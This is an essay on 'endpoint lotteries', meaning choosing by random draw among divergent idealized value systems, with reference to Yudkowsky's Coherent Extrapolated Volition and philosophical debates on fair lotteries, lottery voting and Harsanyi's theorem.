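# Choosing among divergent idealized values by lottery

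## The problem of divergent endpoints and the proposal to draw lots

An endpoint lottery is a method for choosing which values to act on when reflection alone would not settle the matter. Many views in ethics connect what people ought to value with what they would value after idealized reflection, with more knowledge, arguments and time than anyone actually has. A reflective endpoint is the value system that a person or group would hold after this reflection. Two people could reflect without making a mistake and still reach different endpoints, and even one person might reach different endpoints depending on which book they read first. People may therefore have to choose among endpoints as well as find them.

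One response is the overlap rule, which means acting only on what all endpoints, or nearly all, agree on. Another is the endpoint lottery, which means giving each endpoint a probability (its weight), drawing one, and acting on it alone. Drawing lots is a familiar way to decide which of two patients gets a single dose of medicine. It is much less clear that the same reasoning covers an unrepeatable draw that hands over control of everything afterwards.

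Few authors defend the full proposal, and most of the relevant work concerns its parts. Philosophers have argued about lotteries for scarce goods, voting theorists have studied random dictatorship, in which one randomly chosen voter decides the outcome, and some bargaining models use a random draw as the fallback when talks fail.

### Idealized reflection

One detailed attempt to build on idealized reflection comes from AI research. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV), Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a goal for a future superintelligent AI. The programmers would have the system work out what humanity would want under better conditions, and serve that, instead of writing down a list of moral principles.

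The essay starts with Fred, who must choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. His decision is A, but his "volition" in Yudkowsky's sense is B, because he would have asked for B had he known where the diamond was. Most questions about values can't be settled by supplying one missing fact. So for CEV, Yudkowsky imagines people who knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together". He added the last condition because people form their values in company, and a model of someone deciding alone in a padded cell would leave that out.

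He described the quality of such an extrapolation with three quantities, which he called ad hoc:

- Spread covers cases with several probable results. Someone might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, because the outcome depends on quantum events, on unknown facts or on calculations too long for anyone to finish.
- Muddle is self-contradiction. A muddled person would not want the banana after getting it, and would complain after not getting it.
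- Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. At short distance they would readily agree. At medium distance, agreement would take long education and argument, and at long distance the result would be incomprehensible to them.

An endpoint lottery addresses spread but not muddle, since drawing a muddled endpoint does not make it any less confused. The lottery differs most from CEV in how it treats distance. Yudkowsky imagines an 80% probability that humanity's future selves will attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons no one today could follow. He thinks this may be a poor reason to fill present lives with cheesecake, but is probably a good reason to stop people from destroying cheesecakes. In CEV, distance and spread weaken an instruction to do something much faster than they weaken a warning against doing something. An endpoint lottery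 with the same odds would have an 80% chance of pursuing cheesecake at full strength.

### Why endpoints may differ

Small causes can produce a large spread in one person's idealized values. Yudkowsky says that versions of Fred in different branches of a quantum universe, each after years of education, would probably write different AIs. An unresolved question about what kind of person to become can affect millions of later decisions. Reflection can also narrow the range of outcomes. Someone torn between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if they were a nicer person.

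Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on how likely humanity is to reach a near-best future, argues that different people would not converge. People with opposed worldviews agree today on the value of health, wealth and autonomy, but these goods are useful for almost any goal. The agreement weakens once technology lets people pursue exactly what they value. A life optimized for pleasure and a life optimized for satisfying preferences look much the same while both still lack good health, but very different later on. People have also done little moral reflection so far, so their closeness now is little evidence of where more reflection would take them. Similarly, two walkers who leave the same spot on headings one degree apart are only about 17 centimetres apart after 10 metres, but nearly 3 kilometres apart after 100 miles.

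The picture of the walkers assumes that nothing draws people's values together as they reflect, which is disputed. Yudkowsky expected some convergence, because many disagreements rest on different guesses about facts, poor reasoning, or impulses that people would rather not have, and reflection should reduce all of these. He also thought that goodwill adds up across people, as with the wishes of Gandhi and Martin Luther King, whereas the hostile wishes of two opposing nations cancel out.

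Forethought accepts that better information would remove many errors, but doubts that this is enough. Suppose two people both end up as classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible. They still have to agree on what happiness consists of, which experiences are best, and which kinds of brain or machine produce them most efficiently. Forethought calls such open choices "free parameters". The process of reflection also has free parameters, such as how much to trust first intuitions relative to simple theories, or how far the process may move from a person's present preferences.

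This part of the argument relies on moral anti-realism, the view that no moral facts exist independently of anyone's attitudes. If such facts exist, Forethought thinks people are more likely to converge in belief, though they might not act on those beliefs. Nobody has carried out this kind of reflection, so these claims are forecasts. After reflecting, people would plausibly agree about most disasters but disagree about which of many good futures to build.

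### The overlap rule and its cost

CEV acts where the extrapolation "converges rather than diverges". Its test for agreement is not a head count. A weak and muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%, and preventing something takes less agreement than steering the world toward something specific. Where humanity's course has high spread, the system should leave options open and wait for people to decide. The overlap rule is a simpler and stricter relative of this. (Yudkowsky himself loosened the scheme before he had finished the essay. He came to worry that a standing demand for broad agreement would make it too hard to replace bad ground rules, and moved the tests of agreement out of the required starting design.)

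Arbital's later article *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives a simple example. On reflection, nearly everyone would want not to be killed by an AI that turns all matter into paperclips, but people would not agree on pizza toppings. A well-designed AI should therefore prevent the first outcome and not interfere with people's choice of toppings.

The lack of an answer does no harm with pizza, because each person can order separately, but it becomes a problem when people have to share one result. A commenter on the Arbital page points out that many people have preferences about what happens in the world at large, and that realizing any of these takes resources that others want for something else. People can't each decide privately whether to fill a distant galaxy with happy minds or keep it wild. If the overlap rule gives no answer there, either the status quo will continue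 or whoever acts first will decide.

Waiting is sensible if more reflection would resolve the disagreement, but a poor plan if the disagreement is permanent and the opportunity to act is temporary. Forethought describes two views that each rank possible improvements to the world. Their top priorities match, so both sides work on those together until they face a choice where one option leads to a near-best future on the first view but rules one out on the second. Forethought proposes trade. One group might take the Milky Way and the other the remaining galaxies, with each getting nearly everything it cares about. A lottery between the endpoints is a cruder way to settle the same choice, but it does not require the two sides to agree on a trade.

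### How an endpoint lottery would work

Someone first has to decide who is in the pool. CEV includes every living human. Arbital defends this as a simple boundary that people could accept before anyone knows the results, and it includes infants and uncontacted tribes. It excludes other mammals and the dead, partly on the ground that the living could choose to include them later if that turned out to be right. This defence is weaker for a lottery, because a small group that cares strongly about animals could be enough to protect them under CEV, while a lottery protects them only if the winning endpoint happens to include that protection.

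Then come the weights. Arbital's text gives each living person an equal share, and the same commenter lists rivals: weight by current influence, equal weight for every human who has ever lived, weight for future generations, and so on. None of these is so natural that everyone would settle on it. In a lottery each scheme becomes a set of odds. If one person's reflection could end in several places, that person's share has to be split. The weight of an endpoint e is then

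p(e) = Σᵢ wᵢ · qᵢ(e),

where wᵢ is person i's share of the tickets and qᵢ(e) is the probability that i's reflection ends at e. With two people in the pool on equal shares, one certain to reach e and the other 30% likely to, e has a weight of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 65%. For spread that comes from physical chance, the numbers qᵢ at least exist, even if no one can compute them. For spread that comes from the choice between two equally reasonable ways of reflecting, nothing fixes the odds, and someone has to make them up.

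After that, a random device picks one endpoint, and its values take effect over some domain. The domain matters as much as the odds. Those values might govern everything, a fixed share of resources, or only the questions on which the endpoints conflict. The last version is a hybrid that applies the overlap rule first and draws lots for what remains.

A lottery over values can be a draw of quite different things:

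| What the draw picks | What the weight measures | Who or what loses |
|---|---|---|
| A person, whose values then go through idealization | That person's standing in the decision | Other people, who live with the result |
| One of a single person's possible endpoints | How likely that person's reflection is to end there | Versions of the person who will never exist |
| A moral theory | Credence, the degree of belief that the theory is true | A hypothesis |

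The fairness argument applies most naturally when the draw picks a person, as in a medical lottery, because a moral theory can't be treated unfairly. Someone who is 60% confident in utilitarianism and 40% confident in a theory of rights needs a reason other than fairness to choose between them by rolling dice. Even when the draw picks a person, a second draw is needed if that person has several possible endpoints.

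A single draw also differs from a fresh draw for each decision. An endpoint with a weight of 25% has a 75% chance of getting nothing from a single draw. Over 20 independent draws, it wins five on average and has about a 0.3% chance of never winning. Fresh draws therefore give each endpoint close to its share over time. However, one winner may undo what the previous one did, and a winner with control over the procedure can cancel the later draws.

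### What CEV's author says about chance

Yudkowsky's 2004 essay suggests looking for actions that are good enough across the range of possibilities the extrapolation yields, and does not propose a lottery among endpoints. He writes that the young AI "does not guess" when spread and muddle grow too large. It leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, suspends itself, or shuts down in a controlled way. He treats "Humanity wants nothing coherent" as a possible finding, and regards forcing a confident answer out of an inadequate procedure as a serious design error.

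Yudkowsky accepts another kind of luck. Different starting designs might lead to different final systems, each the best by its own standard, and he is content with any of them provided that the result is a good place to live. He jokes that he will roll thirteen dice to set the program's random seeds and then auction the dice on eBay. An endpoint lottery, by contrast, does not require every possible outcome to be acceptable.

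Arbital suggests a coin flip in an example where two people ask for juice and the helper can bring only one kind. The helper should look for a safe juice that both would like. If there is none, the helper should find a kind that one of them likes and the other is lukewarm about, and "flip a coin or something to decide who wins". The coin flip is therefore used only when the search for a compromise fails, and the loser still gets a tolerable drink. Justifying a lottery over the future would take much more argument. A 2023 note on the same page, signed with Yudkowsky's initials, rejects a random dictator even as the starting point for negotiations, because this would give leverage to parties who want terrible outcomes for everyone else.

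### A running example

The options are easier to compare in a small case with three endpoints, A, B and C, weighted 40%, 35% and 25%. The best option by each endpoint's standards (a, b and c respectively) is worthless by the standards of the other two. The remaining options are a compromise, m, and the status quo, s.

| Option | Value by A's standard | Value by B's standard | Value by C's standard |
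|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| m | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| s | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Each column uses its own scale, and comparing columns requires a further assumption. All three endpoints rank m above s, so the overlap rule would permit the move from s to m if these were the only options. With a, b and c also available, unanimity does not settle the choice among a, b, c and m, because any switch between two of them is a loss by at least one endpoint's standard.

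The lottery gives an answer, but how good it looks depends on whether one judges it by people's prospects before the draw (ex ante) or by the results afterward (ex post). Before the draw, A has a 40% chance of 1 and a 60% chance of 0. If these numbers are utilities that can be averaged over chances, A's expected utility is 0.40, B's is 0.35 and C's is 0.25, all above the status quo of 0.1. After the draw, one endpoint has 1 and the other two have 0, which is worse for them than the status quo.

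Before the draw, all three parties would do better by their own standards to trade their lottery tickets for the compromise m (0.7 against 0.40, 0.7 against 0.35 and 0.6 against 0.25). But a plain draw, in which the winner acts only on its own values, can never produce m, because m is nobody's favourite.

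## Philosophical arguments about when a lottery is fair

If everyone would prefer a compromise to a lottery ticket, the lottery needs some merit besides its expected value, and the usual candidate is fairness. Philosophers have worked out what makes a lottery fair mostly by considering kidney allocation, lifeboats and voting, and some of their reasons apply to endpoints much better than others.

### Claims and their proportional satisfaction

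In *Selecting people randomly*, Broome (1984) asked when fairness requires choosing at random among candidates for a good too scarce for all of them, and argued that a utilitarian approach is inadequate. A utilitarian who expects the same benefit from treating either of two patients has no reason to toss a coin. The economist Peter Diamond had pointed out this gap in 1967.

In his 1990 essay *Fairness*, Broome bases his own answer on claims. A claim is a reason to give someone a good that is also a duty owed to that person. A hospital might have many reasons to give a kidney to a surgeon, including the patients the surgeon would go on to treat, but only reasons like the surgeon's own need are claims. Fairness means satisfying claims in proportion to their strength, so equal claims should be satisfied equally, and weaker claims should still be satisfied to some degree.

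Piller stresses in *Treating Broome Fairly* that this makes fairness purely comparative. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, the only perfectly fair course is to give it to neither. Broome does not recommend this, because he also holds that people should satisfy claims and that saving a life is good, and these considerations can outweigh fairness. A lottery is a compromise between fairness and these other considerations. It is fairer than simply giving the kidney to one patient, because it treats both alike up to the draw, but it is less fair than throwing the kidney away, because only one of them ends up with a kidney.

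Whether to hold a lottery depends on whether its benefit is worth the unfairness that remains, and Piller thinks sometimes it is not. Children who can't agree on a Sunday outing may prefer staying home to watching a sibling win the draw, and two rival states may prefer that a prestigious project go to neither.

In the running example, the status quo corresponds to the discarded kidney. It is worth 0.1 by the standards of A, B and C alike, so if their claims are equal and their scales comparable, by Broome's theory it is fairer than the lottery. The case for the lottery over the status quo must then rest on the value the lottery adds. The lottery doesn't have that advantage over the compromise m, whose value is also nearly equal by the three standards.

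Broome extends the argument to unequal claims. If two people are equally hungry, each should have a 50% chance of the only meal. Suppose one of them is now very slightly less hungry. It would be strange if that person's fair chance dropped from 50% to zero. Broome therefore suggests weighting the lottery by the strength of the claims. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, turn this into a formula for a single good: a person with a claim of strength cᵢ gets a chance of

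cᵢ / (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ).

A stronger claim then always brings a better chance, and no genuine claim brings a chance of zero.

Brad Hooker finds weighted lotteries absurd when one claim is much stronger than the other. Suppose one person needs a medicine to save their life, another needs it to save a little finger, and a life matters a thousand times as much. A weighted lottery would expose the first person to a risk of about one in a thousand of dying for the sake of a finger. Piller replies that denying the weaker claimant a chance can be unfair, but so can letting that claimant win, and that the balance between the two depends on the gap between the claims. With claims of 51 to 49, giving the good directly to the stronger claimant denies the other a 49% chance, while a win for the weaker claimant would be barely unfair. With claims of 90 to 10, the weaker claimant loses only a small chance,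 and a win for that claimant would be seriously unfair. Piller concludes that weighted lotteries are fair overall only among claims of similar strength.

Weights of 40%, 35% and 25% are probabilities, and nothing in Broome's theory makes a 40% probability a stronger claim than a 25% probability. The similarity of the weights therefore doesn't show that the claims are close enough in strength for a lottery to be fair.

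Measuring claims is hard even in medicine. Piller would give only a range when comparing the claim to keep an arm with the claim to keep a finger, putting the arm somewhere between 75% and 98%. For people who think such comparisons are always rough, Piller suggests picking a number in the range at random and using it as the arm's chance in the lottery. This doesn't really avoid the need for precision, because picking evenly from the range gives the arm the same overall chance as a lottery fixed at the midpoint, 86.5%. People who disagree about the weights of endpoints could use the same method, but they would first have to agree on the range.

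### What the loser gets

Broome calls an equal chance "a sort of surrogate satisfaction", which suggests that losers get a lesser good in place of the kidney. Henning, in *From Choice to Chance?*, argues that they don't, because a chance, like a can opener, has value only as a step toward the good itself. Suppose several hungry people are waiting for one can of food. If the organizer hands out can openers before allocating the can, everyone should want an opener. But it does not follow that this procedure is better for them than giving the winner the can and the opener together.

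Henning's second example compares two ways of deciding who gets rescued. In one, the rescuer tosses a coin between you and a stranger. In the other, the rescuer saves the person whose name is already on a slip of paper, and you think it equally likely to be either name. Your prospects of survival are 50% either way. If the coin toss also gave you a separate good called a chance, you ought to be willing to accept slightly worse prospects of survival to get it, which seems absurd.

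Piller thinks this misreads Broome, because the lottery partly satisfies the demand of fairness, not the loser's claim to the kidney. The loser gets nothing, but was treated the same as the winner in one respect that matters. On this reading Broome's theory survives Henning's examples, though it offers the losers of an endpoint lottery rather little. In the running example, the losers together hold at least 60% of the tickets, whichever endpoint wins. One can tell them that the procedure treated them properly, but not that they received a share of the future.

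Henning also doubts that anyone has shown a lottery to be morally required. Tossing a coin may spare a rescuer a painful decision, but Henning finds no convincing argument that it is wrong for a rescuer to pick one of two people on a whim.

### Keeping out bad reasons

The political theorist Peter Stone defends lotteries without treating chances as goods. His *Three Arguments for Lotteries* (2010) examines three common arguments for drawing lots: that reasons have run out, that a draw is fair, and that it improves incentives. He argues that all three rely on the same fact, that a lottery decides without using any reasons. He calls this the sanitizing effect. A lottery therefore keeps out bribery and prejudice, but also good judgment. According to a review of his book *The Luck of the Draw* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Stone thinks a lottery is the right method when the bad reasons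 it blocks outweigh the good ones.

*Lotteries, Justice and Probability* (Stone, 2009) argues that a just lottery requires efficient outcomes, fair outcomes and fair treatment. In this account, fair treatment depends only on the intentions of whoever allocates the good, so it can't be seen in the result. Two officials might give a kidney to the same patient, one after a coin toss and the other after a bribe. The allocation is the same, but only the first official treated the patients fairly.

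Stone counts efficiency as part of justice, so he considers wasting the kidney unjust. The reviewer agrees that wasting it would be foolish and wrong, but maintains, like Broome, that equality would count in favour of doing so. According to the reviewer, Stone also seems to conflate preventing partiality with giving equal chances. An official who always goes by alphabetical order shows no partiality, but gives a patient called Zimmerman very little chance of getting the kidney.

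Stone's account applies well to the worry that whoever decides which values an AI or a world government will serve has a bad reason to choose their own. A draw takes that choice away, but it also excludes good reasons, such as that one endpoint is cruel or that a compromise would suit everyone. Bad reasons can also return before the draw, because someone who can't pick the winner may still be able to pick the pool and the weights. For example, counting utilitarianism as twelve endpoints instead of one could greatly change its chance of winning.

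Stone also holds that stronger claims come first, and uses lotteries only to break ties among the strongest. If 40%, 35% and 25% measured the strength of three claims, A should win without a lottery. The uneven weights make sense on his theory only if they result from an equal-chance draw among people, 40% of whom hold A.

### Five people against one

The literature on whether a lottery is fair between groups of different sizes began with a 1977 article by the philosopher John Taurek. In his example, a rescuer can save either five people or one other person, David. Taurek argued that nobody stands to lose more than a life, and that each outcome is worse for the people who die in it, but there is no neutral standpoint from which five deaths are worse than one. He concluded that the rescuer may save either David or the five, and could toss a coin if they want to be fair.

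Most philosophers think the number of people in each group should affect the decision. The rescuer might simply save the five, or might hold a lottery with odds based on the numbers. *The Disrespectfulness of Weighted Survival Lotteries* (2020) defines a proportionally weighted lottery as one that gives each group a chance of survival proportional to its size, here 5/6 for the five and 1/6 for the one.

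| Procedure | Chance for each of the five | Chance for David | Average number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 3 |
| Proportional lottery | 83% | 17% | 4.33 |
| Saving the greater number | 100% | 0% | 5 |

Frances Kamm discussed these odds as the "Procedure of Proportional Chances". Jens Timmermann reaches them by giving each person an equal ticket, and *A New Taurek Problem* describes his aim as making the individuals count rather than their numbers. The rescuer could spin a wheel with six equal segments, each bearing one name, and set off to save the person it picks. If that person is one of the five, the rescuer can save the other four on the same trip, so each of the five has five ways to survive.

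T. M. Scanlon defended saving the greater number with the case of a rescuer who is about to toss a coin between A and B and then notices C beside B. If the rescuer tosses the coin anyway, C's presence has made no difference, and C can reasonably object. Saunders (2009), in *A Defence of Weighted Lotteries in Life Saving Cases*, replies that saving the greater number has the same defect. When three people are on one side and one is on the other, a newcomer who joins the smaller side changes nothing, because the rescuer saves the three either way. In a proportional lottery, each additional person raises their side's chance of being saved, so the same newcomer would shift the odds from 75–25 to 60–40.

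Scanlon grants that weighted lotteries also give each person some influence, but says there is no reason to "reshuffle the moral deck". Saunders reads this as assuming that chance has already decided who ended up in which group. If six people are shipwrecked together, and luck alone puts five in a lifeboat and one in the water, each had an 83% chance beforehand of being among the five. A policy of saving the greater number therefore gives everyone an 83% chance of survival. A proportional lottery would reduce it to 72% (5/6 × 5/6 + 1/6 × 1/6), so everyone would reject it. But suppose the person in the water is David, a fisherman who always sails alone, and the five are tourists who only sail together. David never had a chance of being in the larger group, so he can object to the policy in a way that the unlucky sixth passenger can't.

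The same distinction applies to endpoints. If nobody had any idea where their own reflection would lead, each person could expect a 40% chance of ending up at A, the most common endpoint. Adopting A would then give everyone a 40% chance of getting their way, while the lottery would give them 34.5% (0.4² + 0.35² + 0.25²). People who care only about that chance should then prefer A to the lottery. Real people are more like the fisherman. A member of a small religious community has a fair idea that reflection will not turn them into a typical member of the majority, so they have more reason to want a lottery.

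Iwao Hirose argues against the whole idea of sharing out chances, because he thinks what matters is the good itself. If there are two loaves for two hungry people, one coin toss for both loaves gives them equal chances, but it would obviously be fairer to give them a loaf each. Saunders agrees about the loaves but denies that this counts against lotteries in general. A separate toss for each loaf gives a 50% probability that each person gets one. Drawing a name for the first loaf and giving the second to the other person makes an equal division certain. All of these procedures treat the two people alike, so one should choose among them by their likely outcomes. By that standard, a single draw for control of everything resembles the single toss for both loaves whenever people could instead divide what they are drawing for.

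Hirose also argues that Kamm's procedure either wastes chances or ends up with equal ones, and that similar logic would support an "inverse lottery". Partly in response, Saunders argues that fairness fixes each person's chance, at one in six in the example. Concern for the good then allows the rescuer to raise some people's chances without lowering anyone else's, as when four companions join a trip the rescuer is making anyway. This step favours the larger group because its members can share a rescue, so it does not support an inverse lottery.

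The debate isn't settled. *Can contractualism really avoid aggregation?* argues that contractualists, who test principles by whether anyone could reasonably reject them, should adopt a weighted lottery, because someone could reasonably reject both the coin toss and saving the majority. *The Disrespectfulness of Weighted Survival Lotteries* argues that the weighted lottery fails to treat everyone with equal respect. Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, holds that only the coin toss is fair, but that the rescuer should save the five anyway because the greater good overrides fairness.

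Broome's position doesn't favour an endpoint lottery weighted by group size. The natural counterpart of his coin toss is an even draw that gives each of the three groups a one-third chance. If the numbers matter because of the good at stake, they may justify choosing A or m without a draw. A 40–35–25 lottery needs the reasoning of Timmermann or Saunders, in which each person adds an equal amount to their group's chance of winning.

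### Whether endpoints have claims

A claim in Broome's sense is a duty owed to somebody, so only the people whose reflection leads to an endpoint can have a claim that it be given a chance. If no one in the pool would reach an endpoint, no one has such a claim, however plausible the endpoint is as a moral theory.

It is also unclear that acting on a person's idealized values satisfies that person's claim, since the idealized self may never exist. Suppose a devout believer's idealized self would be an atheist. If the lottery picks the believer, the atheist's values win, and the believer may regard the result as a disaster. A defender of idealization can point to Yudkowsky's example of Fred, who would thank anyone who gave him the box with the diamond. But the comparison is weaker when the actual person would need long persuasion before accepting the result.

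A harder problem is what people can have a claim to. Piller points out that Broome leaves this open and that not every need creates a claim. A neighbour you once helped may owe you an onion, but most people don't. A patient who asks for a kidney wants control only over their own body, whereas a person who asks for their values to govern the future wants power over everyone else. Most people would deny that they owe a stranger even a 1% chance of ruling them. The loser of a medical lottery is also no worse off than if the kidney had never existed, but the loser of an endpoint lottery has to live under the winner's values.

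The best reply is that someone's values will prevail anyway on questions that people can't settle separately, such as what to do with a distant galaxy. Jain and colleagues, following Broome, note that some claims arise only when there is something to allocate. For example, the best candidate for a job has no claim on a company with no openings, but gains one when a job opens. Similarly, nobody may have a standing claim to govern others, but everyone may have a claim to an equal say once a common decision is unavoidable. This reply applies only to decisions that people must make together, so it doesn't support a lottery whose winner also decides how the losers run their private lives. It also doesn't show that an equal say must mean an equal chance of having the only say.

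People excluded from the lottery are in a worse position than its losers, because they never had a ticket. This includes future people, who will live with the result for longer than anyone now alive. Giving them equal tickets could leave the present generation with very little weight. If 99 people will live later for each person alive now, the present generation would have 1% of the tickets. A more serious problem is that who will exist depends partly on who wins. If A's victory would produce a population that holds A's values, and B's victory one that holds B's, one can't count the future supporters of each without first assuming a winner.

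Animals raise a different problem. A pig plausibly has a claim not to suffer, but it probably has no idealized values to enter in the lottery. Someone could hold a ticket on its behalf, but then its interests would depend on whether that person won. It makes more sense to protect such claims by limiting what any winner may do. This also applies to many claims of future people, who have a stronger case for a livable world than for a chance to impose their values on it.

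### One person with several endpoints

Fairness between people is not at issue when all the endpoints belong to one person. Suppose that reading one book first would lead someone to value solitude above all, and reading another first would lead them to value community. Unlike a choice between two patients, acting on either endpoint does not deny anyone else a turn.

Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser described a more fitting idea in their 1977 article *Picking and Choosing*. In their terms, we choose an option when we take it because we prefer it, and we pick one when no preference decides between the options, as a shopper does with identical cans of soup. The shopper has no reason to prefer one can, so waiting for one would mean buying no soup, but they can pick by rolling a die or taking the nearest can.

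Choosing between one person's endpoints is quite different from choosing between cans of soup. If two cans are equally good, a one-cent discount on either should settle the choice, but the same discount on a life of solitude would not settle whether to prefer it to the other endpoint. The two endpoints differ enormously, and there may be no rational way to rank them even though they are not exactly equally good. The person can still pick one, but has more cause to keep thinking, look for a life with some of both, or put off the decision.

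If they do have to pick, a lottery has no special standing. A forecast that their reflection has a 70% chance of ending at solitude is not a reason to give solitude a 70% chance in the draw. Stone's sanitizing effect might still help someone who suspects their own motives, such as a person drawn to whichever endpoint requires the least effort. For others, the draw would also block a preference they may want to count. If a person simply leans toward community now, it is hard to see why they should ignore this and roll a die.

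### Lottery voting

The political system most similar to an endpoint lottery is one in which everybody votes and one ballot, drawn at random, decides. Saunders (2010) calls this lottery voting in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*. It is a form of random dictatorship, the rule central to a theorem by Allan Gibbard about honest voting. Saunders distinguishes three ideas that people often treat as one. In a democracy, decisions respond to members' wishes. Political equality gives each member an equal chance of influence, and under majority rule the option with the most votes wins. Lottery voting satisfies the first two but not the third.

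His case begins with groups that always lose. A minority that knows beforehand it will lose every vote has good reason to call majority rule rigged. In one example, three quarters of a society are "economizers", who want things cheap, and one quarter are "aesthetes", who would pay for clean air and trees. If these values conflict on four decisions, the economizers win all four under majority rule. Coin tosses would give the aesthetes two on average, which is too many for a quarter of the population. Lottery voting gives them one on average, since each decision has a 25% chance of going their way.

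The aesthetes could still lose all four draws. Saunders does not think fairness depends on the actual results. A group that accepts chances instead of guaranteed results also accepts that it may be unlucky. But he reassures an unlucky minority that it has a real chance of winning the next vote, and there is no next vote if a single draw decides the whole future.

Saunders thinks the system suits conflicts of interest in which a persistent minority would otherwise have no influence and no option is objectively terrible. It is easier to justify when people trust each other and the stakes are fairly small, as with friends choosing a restaurant. Where majorities form and dissolve from one issue to the next, he thinks majority rule may well be better. An endpoint lottery over the whole future would involve persistent minorities, but the stakes would not be small and the participants probably would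 not trust each other.

He considers several safeguards against extremists. Courts could strike out options that violate rights before the draw. Voters might behave more responsibly when any ballot could be decisive. An option could also need a minimum share of the votes, perhaps 10%, to have any chance of winning. A, B and C would all meet that threshold. But if the reflection of billions of people led to thousands of endpoints, perhaps none would reach 10%, and the lottery would have no eligible options. Courts are the more promising safeguard, provided that the winner can't abolish them.

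Saunders accepts that lottery voting does not reward moderation the way majority rule does, since a group that might win everything has less reason to settle for half. He hopes public voting and bargaining would help. He also argues some compromises are not worth having, because half a budget may pay for a project that fails. That argument is weak when, as with m, the compromise is worth far more to each side than its chance of total victory.

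### Coin flips and better answers

David Estlund and other critics say that fairness alone can't justify democracy. A coin flip between two policies is perfectly fair, but it is as likely to pick the worse policy as the better one. If people prefer voting to coin flips, they must want something besides fairness, and Estlund thinks this is partly a procedure that tends to find good answers.

Saunders accepts the premise but answers that lottery voting differs from a coin flip. The draw picks a ballot, which somebody cast for an option that seemed good to them. Persuading more people always improves an option's chances, so argument has an effect even when no side can win a majority. Endpoints are likewise the product of a great deal of imagined thinking, so a random endpoint should be far better than a random arrangement of the universe.

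That reply shows that the lottery uses some of the available judgment, but the lottery can still waste most of it. Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting, shows how large the loss can be. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them right, and 101 voters each have an independent 60% chance of choosing correctly. The majority will be right about 98% of the time, compared with 60% for a ballot drawn at random.

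Saunders doubts that politics often meets these conditions, and his best argument is that many disputes have no single right answer. If a society can divide five units of welfare between two equal groups as either (3, 2) or (2, 3), neither result is better overall, and each group may reasonably prefer the larger share. People weighing justice, mercy and deterrence may also find a range of reasonable policies on punishment and no grounds for choosing one over the others.

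How much Estlund's point counts against an endpoint lottery therefore depends on why the endpoints differ. If there are no moral facts, as Forethought's argument for divergence supposes, the lottery discards no evidence about them by ignoring the majority. If there are moral facts, and careful reflection makes people more likely to find them, then agreement among many reflective people is evidence, and letting one ballot override it would be reckless. Someone unsure which of these is true has a reason to prefer procedures that give weight to broad agreement and leave room for correction.

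### Checkerboard laws

Ronald Dworkin's objection in *Law's Empire* (1986) concerns arbitrariness rather than accuracy. He imagined a legislature divided over abortion that bans it for women born in even years and permits it for women born in odd years. Dworkin thought nearly everyone would reject such "checkerboard" laws, even though they seem to divide the outcome fairly by giving each side half of what it wants. He thought this shows that people value what he called integrity, the requirement that a state act on one coherent set of principles toward all its citizens, even when they disagree about which set is right.

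Lottery voting seems liable to the same charge, since different groups win different draws. Saunders replies that majority rule can be inconsistent too. One majority may vote to cut taxes, another to spend more on schools and a third to spend more on defence, though the budget allows only two of the three. He adds that if two measures make sense only together, people can vote on them as a package, and if one merely goes well with the other, they can hold the second vote after they know the result of the first. He also notes that Dworkin applied the demand for integrity to matters of principle and not to ordinary policy, so a patchwork of decisions about parks and roads would not violate it.

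A single draw of a whole endpoint avoids the patchwork. The winning values may be odd, but they come from one source and apply to everyone, so a woman's rights don't depend on her year of birth. The objection is stronger against versions designed to be kinder to losers. A new draw for each decision could permit abortion one year and ban it the next. The hybrid of overlap rule and lottery could combine A's view of punishment with C's view of free will, producing a combination that neither supports.

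Dworkin could still object that the losers live under principles that their society adopted for no reason of principle. A defender of the draw can reply that the reason was to treat people equally when they could not agree, which is also how majority rule is justified to the people who are outvoted. Saunders suspects that there is an unavoidable trade-off between the fairness of giving every group some satisfaction and the consistency of letting one group decide everything. A single endpoint draw achieves full consistency but leaves the losing groups with only the chance they had before the draw.

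## Equal chances and equal outcomes in welfare theory

After an endpoint lottery, the losers are left only with having had a chance. Welfare economists have argued since the 1960s about whether having had a chance makes a result any better. The dispute grew out of a theorem implying that it makes no difference.

### Harsanyi's theorem

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi (1955) considered a social observer, someone who ranks options on behalf of a whole society when the results are uncertain. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, state his theorem with three premises:

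- Each person's preferences satisfy the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, so the person ranks lotteries by expected utility.
- The observer's preferences satisfy the same axioms.
- The observer follows the Pareto principle. If everyone is indifferent between two options, so is the observer. If at least one person prefers an option and nobody prefers the alternative, the observer prefers it too.

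It follows that the observer ranks every lottery p by a weighted sum of individual utilities:

W(p) = a₁U₁(p) + a₂U₂(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p) + b.

Here Uᵢ(p) is person i's expected utility from p, each aᵢ is a positive number, and the constant b does not affect the ranking.

These modest-looking premises leave no reason to draw lots. Suppose the observer in the running example uses 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 as the numbers aᵢ. Option a then scores 0.40 and the compromise m scores 0.675. The lottery scores 0.345, the probability-weighted average of its possible results' scores. An average can't exceed the highest number in it, so this observer never strictly prefers a draw to its best possible result. The observer would choose m or, if m were unavailable, give everything to A.

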